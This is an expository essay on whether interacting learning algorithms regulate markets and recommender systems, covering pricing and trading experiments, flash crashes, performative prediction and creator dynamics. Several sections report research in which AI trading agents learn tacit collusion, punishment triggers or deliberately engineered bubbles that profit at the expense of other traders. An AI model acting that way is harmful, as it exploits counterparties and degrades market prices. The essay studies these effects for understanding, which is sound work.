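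In a laboratory, an experimenter could stop the programs from learning and force one to raise its price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did with Q-learners. Economists who study real fuel stations have to wait for an accident, such as a fault that leaves one station's price stuck, and even then the programs may go on learning. A rise in margins is good evidence that drivers were harmed, but it tells us little about what keeps the margins high.

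Even so, the result suggests how selection could operate. If margins rise only where both stations use the software, owners in those places have more reason to keep it, so pairs of adopters might last longer than single adopters, whatever causes the higher margins.

### Selection or a sieve?

Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* gives conditions for judging whether this would be the kind of selection that builds adaptations. It does not discuss markets, but one can apply the conditions to a single market in which owners keep changing their programs.

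Selection is cumulative when it keeps small improvements and builds on them. Arthur illustrates this with a lock that has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who spins every wheel once a second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to hit a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about 10 minutes, even when the wheels are solved one at a time.

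For this to happen, a system's features must vary at random, and some of its states must last longer than others. The variation must also stay below an error threshold. If a lock's correct wheels slip too often, it loses progress as fast as it makes it, and the search is no better than guessing.

Markets clearly have variation, since owners adopt, abandon and retrain programs, though with profit in mind and not purely at random. Some price regimes also last longer than others, but it is less clear that high-price regimes do. Owners who earn good profits might leave their programs alone, but those profits also attract new sellers and give every seller a reason to undercut.

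The error threshold may be the hardest condition to meet. Replacing one Q-learner with another that has no information about its rival's behavior can undo most of what the pair has achieved. Luo and colleagues' fast learners needed up to three months of frequent price changes to build up high profits with an unfamiliar rival. If owners replaced their programs every few weeks, little might remain for the next program to build on. Retraining that starts from the old program's table would lose less, and a language model given its predecessor's notes and price history might lose very little.

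Without such inheritance, the market may only remove fragile price regimes and leave sturdy ones, which need not have improved. Weathering similarly dissolves the feldspar and mica in granite and leaves the quartz as sand, without making any grain of quartz tougher. Arthur does not count this weathering as cumulative selection, and puts the simplest version of Doolittle's selection by survival in the same category.

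Markets can seem good at stabilising themselves just because fragile price regimes end sooner than sturdy ones. Suppose that half of all new regimes are fragile and last one month on average, while the other half are sturdy and last 20 months. An economist who looked at a market at a random moment would find a sturdy regime about 95 percent of the time, but the next regime to form would still have only an even chance of being sturdy.

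Under cumulative selection, the share of newly formed regimes that are sturdy should rise, because each new regime would keep something from the ones before it. Neither Lee nor Luo and colleagues could measure this share, since their markets ran for a fixed time and no owner replaced a program in response to its results. Economists could look for such a rise in real markets if they had records of when each seller changed its software and how long each price pattern lasted.

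A software vendor could also create a more familiar kind of selection, in which successful regimes in effect reproduce, by copying the settings from its most profitable customers' markets into other markets. But if the vendor copied those settings because they kept prices high, it would come close to designing the regime, which would then no longer be a good example of regulation without a designer.

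Even a market that met all of Arthur's conditions would not necessarily have a goal. The conditions are broad enough that a population's sex ratio meets them. When males are scarce, parents of sons tend to have more grandchildren, so the ratio moves back towards one half. Arthur also describes this process as selection acting on the ratio itself, because ratios near one half last longest, and holds that neither description replaces the other. Someone who sees only equilibria could therefore accept that a market's prices had adapted in this sense.

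## Do trading algorithms steady a market or destabilise it?

Each shop sets its own price, but traders in a financial market share one price, which rises when they buy and falls when they sell. A market price therefore resembles Daisyworld's temperature more closely than a shop's price does, because every participant affects it and is affected by it. This feedback can steady the price or destabilise it. A trader who buys an asset because it has become too cheap slows a fall in its price, while one who sells because the price is falling speeds the fall up.

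### Trading on private information

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied whether trading programs can learn to restrain their trading for their joint benefit. Their simulated market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, a few informed speculators learn what an asset is worth and place orders. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to trade with everyone, sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Heavy buying suggests that someone has good news, so the price rises with the total. The market also contains "information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, without trying to work out why it moved.

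Suppose two speculators learn that an asset is worth $12 more than everyone else expects, and each share they order raises the price by 1 cent. If both order 400 shares, the price rises by $8, and each speculator makes $4 a share, or $1,600. Neither could do better by changing its order alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If both ordered 300 shares, the price would rise by only $6 and each would make $1,800. But either could make $2,025 by increasing its order to 450 shares while the other stayed at 300.

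Timid orders in this market are like high prices among sellers, but they also make the price less accurate, leaving it $6 below the asset's true value instead of $4.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, two of them in the main setting. Each program received as input the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value, and chose among 15 order sizes. Sessions ran until no program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods across the experiments. At one trade a second, nonstop, that would take between eight months and nearly 1,600 years.

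### Price triggers and bad luck

The programs often ended up trading timidly and earning more than the Nash profit. One possible reason is a price-trigger strategy, in which the speculators trade timidly as long as the price stays near the level that timid trading should produce. If the price passes a threshold, they treat this as a sign that one of them has ordered too much, and they all trade at the Nash level for a while.

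In the example, timid trading should raise the price by $6, but a speculator who orders 450 shares raises it by $7.50. The speculator gains $225 in one period and then loses $200 in each period of punishment, so the certainty of two such periods would be enough to deter cheating. If the noise traders' orders usually come to about 10 shares, they move the price by 10 cents, and the extra $1.50 is easy to see. If their orders usually come to about 1,000 shares, they move the price by $10 at random, and nobody can detect the extra $1.50.

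Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers can support timid trading only if the market has little noise and many information-insensitive investors. When such investors are few, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders. Speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, so the price reveals too little about their orders for them to monitor one another.

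In simulations that met both conditions, the trained programs behaved much as the theory predicts. After a large price deviation, they traded about as aggressively as in the Nash equilibrium, and they all earned less.

When noise is high or information-insensitive investors are few, the programs do not learn to punish, but they still trade timidly. Suppose noise traders happen to buy 1,000 shares in the same period as a speculator. The price rises by an extra $10, which costs the speculator $4,000 on an order of 400 shares and $3,000 on an order of 300. If the noise traders sell 1,000 shares instead, the speculator gains the same amounts.

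Good and bad luck do not cancel out over time for a Q-learner. After good luck, it keeps choosing the same order, and later results correct its inflated estimate, but after bad luck it stops choosing that order, so its estimate stays too low. Large orders bring larger swings in results, so the program is more likely to abandon them. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias. It leads to a self-confirming equilibrium like those among sellers.

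The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Price triggers | Over-pruning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it prevails | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of more noise on the speculators' extra profit | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of more weight on future profit | Raises it | Little effect |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

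*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the programs' profits are well above the competitive level when noise is low and when it is high, but not in between. These profits come from either price triggers, which Goldstein and his co-authors call "artificial intelligence", or a learning bias, which they call "artificial stupidity". Under both mechanisms, prices are less informative and the market is less liquid, so it is harder to trade without moving the price.

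Competition may not remove this bias, even though a speculator with a better program could exploit the others. Over-pruning is worse when the learning rate is high, because the program then discounts old results faster. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose their own learning rates, the programs sometimes all settled on cruder learning, although any one of them could have earned more by switching to a better method alone. Human owners might make that switch to earn the extra profit.

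### Ordinary caution or collusion?

The financial commentator Aaron Brown (2025) thinks there is nothing unusual to explain. He points out in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that colluding means having a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, so that traders collude if they jointly earn more than the Nash profit and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Goldstein adds that regulators have looked for communication or intent because people struggle to coordinate without them, and that programs may not have this difficulty.

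Much of the caution in these markets is normal. Even in the Nash equilibrium, each speculator stops at 400 shares because a larger order would raise the price it pays. But this does not explain why a speculator would order only 300 shares when its rival also orders 300, since it could make $225 more by ordering 450. Either something deters it or it has misjudged what the larger order would earn. If it has misjudged, calling this "collusion" is misleading, even though the traders on the other side lose just as much.

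Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for deterrence with a version of the impulse-response test. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two markets. Both markets used the same random draws, so the deviation caused nearly all of any difference. Their collusion index equals 1 when trading is at the level that maximises the traders' joint profit.

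A pair of Q-learners scored 0.86, but neither reacted when the other deviated, and the deviation raised the deviator's profit by 23 percent of a period's Nash profit. Programs that counted only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even more cautiously and scored 1.24. The bias disappeared when each program also calculated what its other possible orders would have earned. These results strongly support the explanation based on bad luck.

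The evidence on price triggers is less clear. In a market with a tenth of the noise, the rival responded to a deviation, but so weakly that deviating was still profitable. How far this counts against price triggers depends on how many information-insensitive investors the market had, since Dou and colleagues predict that the threat is effective only when there are many such investors.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to trade by rewarding them for profit. Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself, sometimes learned to order a number of units exactly equal to the asset's value stated in its instructions. In a market where noise trading was twice as large as the variation in the asset's value, this rule earned 15 percent more than the Nash profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. Yet the model's orders did not depend on its rival, and it traded the same way when it was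 alone.

If noise trading were half as large, the same rule would score −1.66 by Tran and Yu's formula, which means trading far more aggressively than in ordinary competition. Feedback that regulated the traders' joint profit would have adjusted their orders to the market.

Language models can sometimes learn to enforce high prices. In a pricing game, Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that kept undercutting it and learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, copies of the trained model then made large price cuts unprofitable for each other. None of the runs produced the longer price war that would have deterred the original rival, because the models rarely tried one.

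### Prices that drift and prices from outside

In Kyle's model, informed speculators pull the price towards the asset's value by trading. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) studies a market without such speculators. One learning agent represents all the market makers and chooses how strongly each trade moves the price. Another represents everyone who trades with them and chooses how much to buy or sell. Both value their holdings at the current market price.

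Suppose the market makers hold 60 shares, the other traders hold 40, and the price is $10. A trade that pushes the price up by 1 percent adds $6 to the market makers' wealth and $4 to the other traders'. Both groups therefore benefit from higher prices, even though they are on opposite sides of every trade.

If buying and selling are equally likely, and each purchase raises the price by 2 percent while each sale lowers it by 1 percent, the price drifts upwards by about 0.5 percent per trade relative to the asset's value. After about 140 trades, it is twice what it would have been without the effects of trading. Foscari and colleagues prove that a common learning method, which takes small steps in whatever direction seems to raise the reward, reaches strategies with this kind of drift in finite time.

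In this model, the gap between price and value grows without limit, so nothing holds the price steady. The total amounts of cash and shares never change, so the agents' joint gain exists only on paper, and they could not all sell at the price used to value their shares. Real markets also contain traders who profit by selling overpriced assets, which should limit the gap.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) found competition instead. Their programs were market makers that earned the spread, the difference between their buying and selling prices. Program A averaged 506 units of profit when it was alone in the market. When it shared the market with program B1, A averaged 193 and B1 averaged 275, and the average spread was narrower than when A was alone.

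Wang and colleagues saw no evidence of collusion between the two programs. They think this is probably because the asset's price followed a random path that the programs could not influence. This fits the theory of Foscari and colleagues, in which the shared interest exists only because trades move the price.

However, A's strategy was fixed while B1 trained, so the two programs never adapted to each other. Two copies of B1 earned 442 together, almost the same as the 437 that one copy earned alone, and their spread was no narrower. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about market makers that keep learning from one another.

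### Collapse and recovery

The best-known runaway episode among trading programs is the flash crash of May 2010. According to US regulators' joint report later that year, an investor's program was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Many other traders withdrew as prices fell. Like the two booksellers' programs on Amazon, the selling program followed a fixed rule rather than learning.

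*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models a similar withdrawal among agents that do adapt. Some traders, the herd, buy after every rise and sell after every fall. Others care only about profit and can "ride" the herd by trading just ahead of it. Riding makes trends last longer, so it is more profitable when more traders do it. In one example, the share of traders riding fell to about 1 percent after learning when it started at 15 percent, but rose to 98 percent when it started at 40 percent. The average run of falling prices lasted 2.6 periods with the herd alone and 3.6 with everyone riding.

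In this model, traders who pay a fee for each trade always lose money on average when they trade against the herd. Market makers can afford to do so because they earn a spread. In Aldridge's example, a market maker earns 0.2 on each unit it takes from the herd and loses an average of 0.3 times the chance that the price keeps moving in the same direction, so it breaks even when that chance is two thirds.

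When all the market makers are active, they cancel the effect of 0.3 units of the riders' capital. If the riders have 0.51 units, the remaining 0.21 is just enough to raise the chance to two thirds. Above 0.51 units, the collapse threshold, market makers lose money and start to leave. Each departure makes trends last longer and increases the losses of those who stay, so all of them leave. The average run of falling prices jumps from 3.0 to 3.4 periods.

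A small fall in the riders' capital does not bring the market makers back. Without them, nothing offsets the riders, so the chance does not drop to two thirds until the riders' capital falls to 0.21. Between 0.21 and 0.51, the market can be stable with or without market makers, depending on its history. This is called hysteresis, and it also kept Daisyworld's daisies from returning as soon as the sun dimmed a little.

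The market makers are less effective regulators than the daisies. White daisies spread as their planet warms, but these market makers already take as much of the herd's trade as they can, so they take no more when more riders arrive. They shorten trends overall, but each new rider still has its full effect until the threshold. At that point the market makers leave, which makes matters worse.

A collapse of this kind may also be hard to foresee, because two markets can have the same volatility even if one is full of traders who follow the herd and the other of traders who go against it. In Aldridge's example, the average run of falls lasts 6.3 periods in the first market and 1.2 in the second. A regulator therefore has to check how often a price move goes in the same direction as the last one. In hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026, Aldridge found no clear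 tendency for moves either to continue or to reverse, so the model describes a possible danger more than an observed one.

Feedback can also grow without a sudden collapse. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models AI traders that rely partly on the same signal and whose forecasts influence the outcomes they forecast. In this model, the market becomes more fragile at an increasing rate as AI adoption rises, even if it has only one equilibrium.

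### Language models and planners

Traders that run on the same language model may also react alike. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models trade and then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that make the same decisions. In runs without an attacker, they started with a crash of 9.2 percent, about the size of the 2010 crash. When 400 agents used a model that sells as prices fall, the crash deepened to 17.3 percent. This effect depends on the model selling as prices fall, and a model that bought instead might soften a crash.

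Real investors show signs of becoming more alike. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a study by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of nearly one million institutional fund holdings. It found that portfolios became more similar as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more. Similar holdings make it more likely that many funds will want to sell the same assets at once, though they do not cause a crash by themselves.

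Programs that plan ahead may even create instability for profit. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents Dou's research with Goldstein and Ji on speculators that anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. The market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen. Knowledge at Wharton covered the research in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

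Suppose good news makes an asset worth $12 more. Speculators buy together, trend followers join in, and the price rises by $20. The speculators then sell to the trend followers before the price falls back to what the asset is worth.

This is harder to coordinate than timid trading. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish anyone who broke the plan. In simulations, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate price trigger. The programs made the market much more fragile when trend-following was strong. A forced-deviation test like Tran and Yu's would help show whether the triggers really deter anyone.

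The planners made prices respond too much to news, whereas the simpler Q-learners in the earlier experiments made them respond too little. In both cases the speculators profited from a gap between price and value.

### Trading halts

The flash crash in the futures market ended when an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover. US exchanges later introduced a similar rule for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. If a large company's share price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5 percent above or below its recent average, trading in the shares stops for five minutes.

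These halts are regulation in the ordinary engineering sense. People chose the variable, the acceptable range and the response, so a market that recovers because of a halt shows designed regulation, as a room with a thermostat does. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model prevented the agents from deepening the crash. However, none of the 15 published designs they reviewed describes a halt that works without waiting for the language model to respond.

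Other measures are partly designed. Aldridge shows that paying market makers for each trade they absorb would raise both the collapse threshold and the recovery point. The authorities would set the payment, but market makers would still decide whether to trade. A uniform fee on all trades could drive riders away but would not give them a reason to trade against the herd. To look for regulation that arises by itself, an experimenter would have to remove halts and special payments before disturbing the market.

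### What the traders depend on

With those measures removed, the most promising source of regulation is ordinary competition between informed speculators. Dou and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the example of the two speculators who each order 400 shares and leave the price $4 below the asset's value. Suppose noise traders start buying an extra 100 shares each period. If the speculators did not respond, the price would rise by another $1 and the gap would shrink to $3.

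Once the speculators have learned to expect the extra buying, each does best to order about 367 shares. The price then rises by only 33 cents, and the gap is $3.67. The speculators' responses cancel two thirds of a lasting disturbance, whereas the responses of the two imaginary sellers made one larger.

The gap is also the speculators' profit per share, so they depend on it. This comes close to Gaia-like regulation, because undesigned feedback through a shared price partly protects something that some of the participants need. But the speculators' profit is a loss to those who trade with them, and the gap is the error in the price, which makes the market less useful to anyone who relies on prices for information. On Daisyworld, by contrast, both kinds of daisy need a mild temperature.

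This regulation requires no threats, and carrying one out would work against it. When the price rises far enough to set off a price trigger, the speculators increase their combined order from 600 to 800 shares, which pushes the price higher still. The trigger can protect the gap only by discouraging large orders in advance.

Learning programs also may not respond as well as the two speculators in the example. Tran and Yu's trained Q-learners did not react to a single unusual order, and programs that never react would not cancel any part of a lasting change. To find out, an experimenter would have to add orders period after period while the programs were still learning.

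Other traders depend on different variables. Market makers need short trends and leave when trends last too long, much as white daisies die out when their planet overheats. Planning speculators need trend followers to push the price away from the asset's value, so they would lose their profit if the price stayed accurate.

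## Recommender systems and the people who adapt to them

On a video or music platform, a learning program interacts mostly with people. Users' tastes shift with what they watch, and creators change what they make to suit the program, so it is harder than in a market to say where the system ends. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) draws the boundary around the recommender, the users and the creators, and treats them as three coupled systems, each with its own changing state. An engineer who counted only the program as the system could find it steady while the users' tastes drifted.

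A single platform with human users contains only one learning program, so it is not yet a case of independently trained algorithms. Several programs interact when platforms compete for the same users or when creators use learning tools. But the case with one program has the simplest mathematics, and the other cases build on it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Recommendations are performative because people watch what a platform shows them, and the platform then trains its next model on what they watched.

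Suppose a platform gives cooking videos the same share of the feed as their share of viewing since the last update. If it never recommended cooking, users would still search for it and spend 10 percent of their viewing time on it. Each percentage point of the feed adds another 0.8 points of viewing. Every retraining therefore sets

new share = 0.1 + 0.8 × last share

If the share starts at 10 percent, it rises to 18, 24.4 and 29.5 percent. If it starts at 90 percent, it falls to 82, 75.6 and 70.5 percent. After ten retrainings the shares are about 46 and 54 percent, and both end at 50. Nobody chose that value, which is 0.1 divided by 1 − 0.8. If users responded by 0.5 points instead of 0.8, the share would settle at 20 percent.

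At 50 percent, retraining changes nothing, because the model already fits the data that it helps to produce. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ / β

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that people's behaviour can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise.
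- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss can have. When γ is large, even a small departure from the best model is costly, so the data determine the best model firmly.

In the cooking example, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of viewing. Its slope changes by 2 for each unit of change in either share, so β and γ are both 2, and γ / β is 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.8, which is below 1, so the condition holds. The proof shows that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ / γ, which is 0.8 here. This factor works like a loop gain.

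If any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so repeated retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could cause something similar if every driver avoided whichever road it predicted to be busy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this field, reports that researchers have extended the stability results to neural networks. It also describes variants that slow retraining to prevent large jumps.

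### Stable is not the same as best

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a version with a film instead of a coin, a viewer finishes the film 70 percent of the time if the platform predicts 50 percent. Each additional percentage point in the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 points, perhaps because the platform promotes the film more.

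The stable prediction is 75 percent, because the viewer then finishes the film exactly 75 percent of the time. A prediction of 83 percent has a lower average squared error, even though the viewer then finishes the film only about 77 percent of the time. The higher prediction makes the viewer's behaviour less random, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

The stable point can even be the worst available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for stable points end at the model with the highest error when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining converges to that model as reliably as it would to a better one, so convergence is not evidence that a system has reached a goal.

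This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, since the platform has no data on how users would behave if it recommended something else.

### Several platforms with the same users

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to several learners whose models all influence one another's data. Their examples include navigation apps whose forecasts jointly affect traffic, and ride-hailing companies whose customers compare prices. If ε and β with the subscript i belong to learner i, and γ now measures the curvature of the learners' joint problem, repeated retraining leads to a single stable state if

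√(the sum, over all learners, of (βᵢ × εᵢ / γ)²) < 1

Each learner adds to the sum, so platforms that would each settle alone may not do so when they share an audience. Suppose two platforms share the cooking audience. On each, viewing still rises by 0.8 points for each point of cooking in its own feed, and now also by 0.4 points for each point in the other's. The left side of the condition is then about 1.26. If both feeds start at 10 percent cooking, they rise to 22, 36 and then 54 percent, and after six retrainings they show only cooking.

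Suppose instead that cooking videos on one platform satisfy viewers' appetite for them, so that each point there takes 0.4 points of viewing from the other platform. Any small difference between the platforms then grows until cooking makes up 50 percent of one feed and none of the other. Which platform ends up with the cooking videos may depend on chance.

Narang and colleagues distinguish these stable states from Nash equilibria. In a stable state, each learner's model is the best one for the data it has, but a different model might do better once the data changed in response to it. A Nash equilibrium rules this out, and Narang and colleagues need stronger conditions to guarantee that learners can find one.

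Competition between platforms may soon involve another kind of learner, a personal software agent that searches on each user's behalf. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) models an agent that asks several platforms for suggestions, shortlists some, and updates the platforms' reputations using feedback after each purchase. It cites earlier work showing that competition between platforms need not serve users.

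*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) tested this in simulated markets. When the agents learned, the average gain was negative over the first 64 rounds but eventually reached 0.048. In a separate test, the researchers added weaker platforms that offered nothing better, and the measured distortion rose from 0.005 with four platforms to 0.056 with 32. Adding competitors is therefore not enough to keep recommendations close to what users want.

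### Narrowing tastes

Before this theory existed, researchers studied the loop mostly by simulation. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, added ten new items each round and compared several common recommenders. It measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user. The benchmark was a recommender given every user's exact tastes.

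Users' tastes were fixed, so only their behaviour changed. When a recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the benchmark. When it retrained every round on all the data so far, the excess similarity kept growing, and users did not gain enjoyment from their choices. Those who lost the most enjoyment tended to be the ones whose choices had become most similar to their neighbours'.

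*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets tastes change. In its simulation, users become more interested in items they click and less interested in items they ignore. The recommender shows five items at a time. With every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the users' strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. More accurate knowledge of the user sped up this narrowing, and random recommendations only slowed it.

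Jiang and colleagues conclude that the drift comes from the users' own dynamics, which the recommender can speed up or slow down. A pool of items that keeps growing fast enough can prevent the drift, because the platform never has to show any item too often. But they prove permanent runaway only by assuming that high interest tends to rise further and low interest to fall further. Doolittle complained that regulation was built into Daisyworld, and runaway is similarly built into this model. In the cooking example, a response of 0.8 gives a stable share, while a response above 1 would give runaway. The outcome depends on how people react, which modelers have to assume in a simulation.

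More recent simulations start from real records of behaviour. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) uses data from online retail and music streaming to examine a puzzling earlier finding, that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less so. It attributes most of the puzzle to comparing only the final states of simulations in which recommenders had more or less influence. When that influence is held fixed, each person's variety falls as the feedback loop runs, with every recommender in both datasets. This supports the older concern about narrowing, though the users' reactions are still simulated.

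### Creators who chase the recommender

Musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. As creators keep adapting to the recommender and to one another, their choices may or may not settle into a stable pattern.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give an example with two creators and three users. The first creator can make video A or video B, and the second can make only video C. The numbers show how well each video would satisfy each user, from 0 to 1:

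| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Video B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Video C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the platform shows each user the best match, the first creator makes A, because A wins two users and B would win only one. This outcome is an equilibrium, but the users' total satisfaction is 2.0, when it would be 2.6 with B.

In other cases, there is no equilibrium in which each creator sticks to one choice. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz construct a game like rock, paper, scissors, in which each of three topics wins two of the three users from one rival topic and loses two to the other. Whatever the creators are making, at least one of them would gain by switching. They prove that no recommendation rule can at once meet their fairness conditions, always show the user something and guarantee a stable state.

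They therefore propose a rule that sometimes shows nothing. With two creators, the better match appears with a probability equal to its satisfaction score minus half of its rival's score, and the worse match with a probability equal to half its own score. In the example, the first creator can now expect 0.70 views from A and 1.60 from B, so it makes B. Under this rule the creators' game is a potential game, so creators who keep making changes that benefit themselves are certain to settle. The platform's designer produced that stability by choosing the rule, with the drawback that some slots stay empty.

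### One genre or many

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) examines when creators converge on one kind of content. It represents users and content as arrows. The direction of a content arrow represents genre, and its length represents quality. The platform shows each user the content that best fits that user's arrow. Producing content of quality q costs q to the power b, so a larger b makes high quality more expensive relative to low quality.

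No creator can settle on a single piece of content in this model, because if two creators tie, either can win the users they share by making slightly better content. But there is always an equilibrium in which all creators choose content at random with the same probabilities, so the overall mix can stay constant while individual choices vary.

With two equally large groups of users whose arrows are at an angle θ, an equilibrium with a single genre exists only if b is at most

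2 / (1 − cos θ)

If the groups have nothing in common, θ is 90 degrees and the threshold is 2. It rises to 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees, since one video can more easily please similar groups. A video with a quality of 1 for each of two unrelated groups needs a total length of √2. At the threshold, where b is 2, this video costs 2, the same as two separate videos with a quality of 1 for one group each. When b is 3, it costs about 2.8, so specialising is cheaper.

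The number of creators does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how many genres appear. Above the threshold, any finite number of creators will spread across infinitely many blends of the two tastes, and two distinct genres remain only in the limit of infinitely many creators. Creators earn no profit when they all make the same genre, but can earn one when they specialise, because fewer rivals compete for each audience.

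### Creators that learn and creators that use AI

Creators may never find an equilibrium even if one exists, so recent models give them explicit learning rules. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), a creator tries a small random change and keeps it if the payoff does not fall. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) adds chance to a similar rule and finds that creators with noisy rewards get stuck with mediocre content. Chance can lower the reward for a good change or raise it for a bad one, so the creator keeps some of the wrong changes. Bad luck misled the trading programs in much the same way.

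Publishers also compete for citations in the answers that generative AI gives. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) finds that publishers can reach a stable state, but that this is far from guaranteed, even when they all have complete information about the game. It adds that rules under which publishers do not reach a stable state may still have advantages for overall welfare. Stability and benefit therefore need separate evidence, as they do in the Gaia debate.

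In the model of *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), every creator can either work by hand or use the same generative AI tool. At equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand, and some strictly prefer the tool. The mix of content on the platform is distorted whatever the platform pays, unless the tool perfectly reproduces the undistorted mix. Because creators share one tool, they also lose some independence, as sellers do when they run on the same language model.

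A platform can also sell AI-generated content itself. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells as much of this content as it can without driving away a human creator whose participation it needs. The platform's owner keeps the creator just willing to stay because that is the most profitable arrangement. An outside observer who saw human work survive at a steady level might wrongly suspect that the market was protecting it.

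### YouTube with simulated viewers

None of these models shows how real platforms behave. Viewing records alone can't show this either, because people who watch extreme videos may have chosen them or followed recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used automated viewers to separate the effects of choice and recommendation in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023).

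They took the histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right news, who are rare. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the real user's next 60 videos. The other three ignored the user's choices. One took the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

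On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied real users. The difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long, but they stayed on the homepage longer.

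*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found a similar shift away from politics on YouTube Shorts. Recommendations that started from videos about the South China Sea or a Taiwanese election became much less relevant right after the first step and drifted towards unrelated entertainment. Longer simulated viewing times made the drift more sustained.

These results count against the idea that YouTube's recommender drives every viewer towards extremes. But scripted bots, like a frozen seller in a pricing experiment, don't adapt, so they test only the recommender's half of the loop. The whole loop might behave differently if a real person's taste shifts a little with each video.

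### Switching the feed on and off

Field experiments also capture how real users respond to a recommender system. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions between the algorithmic and chronological feeds on the social network X. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed.

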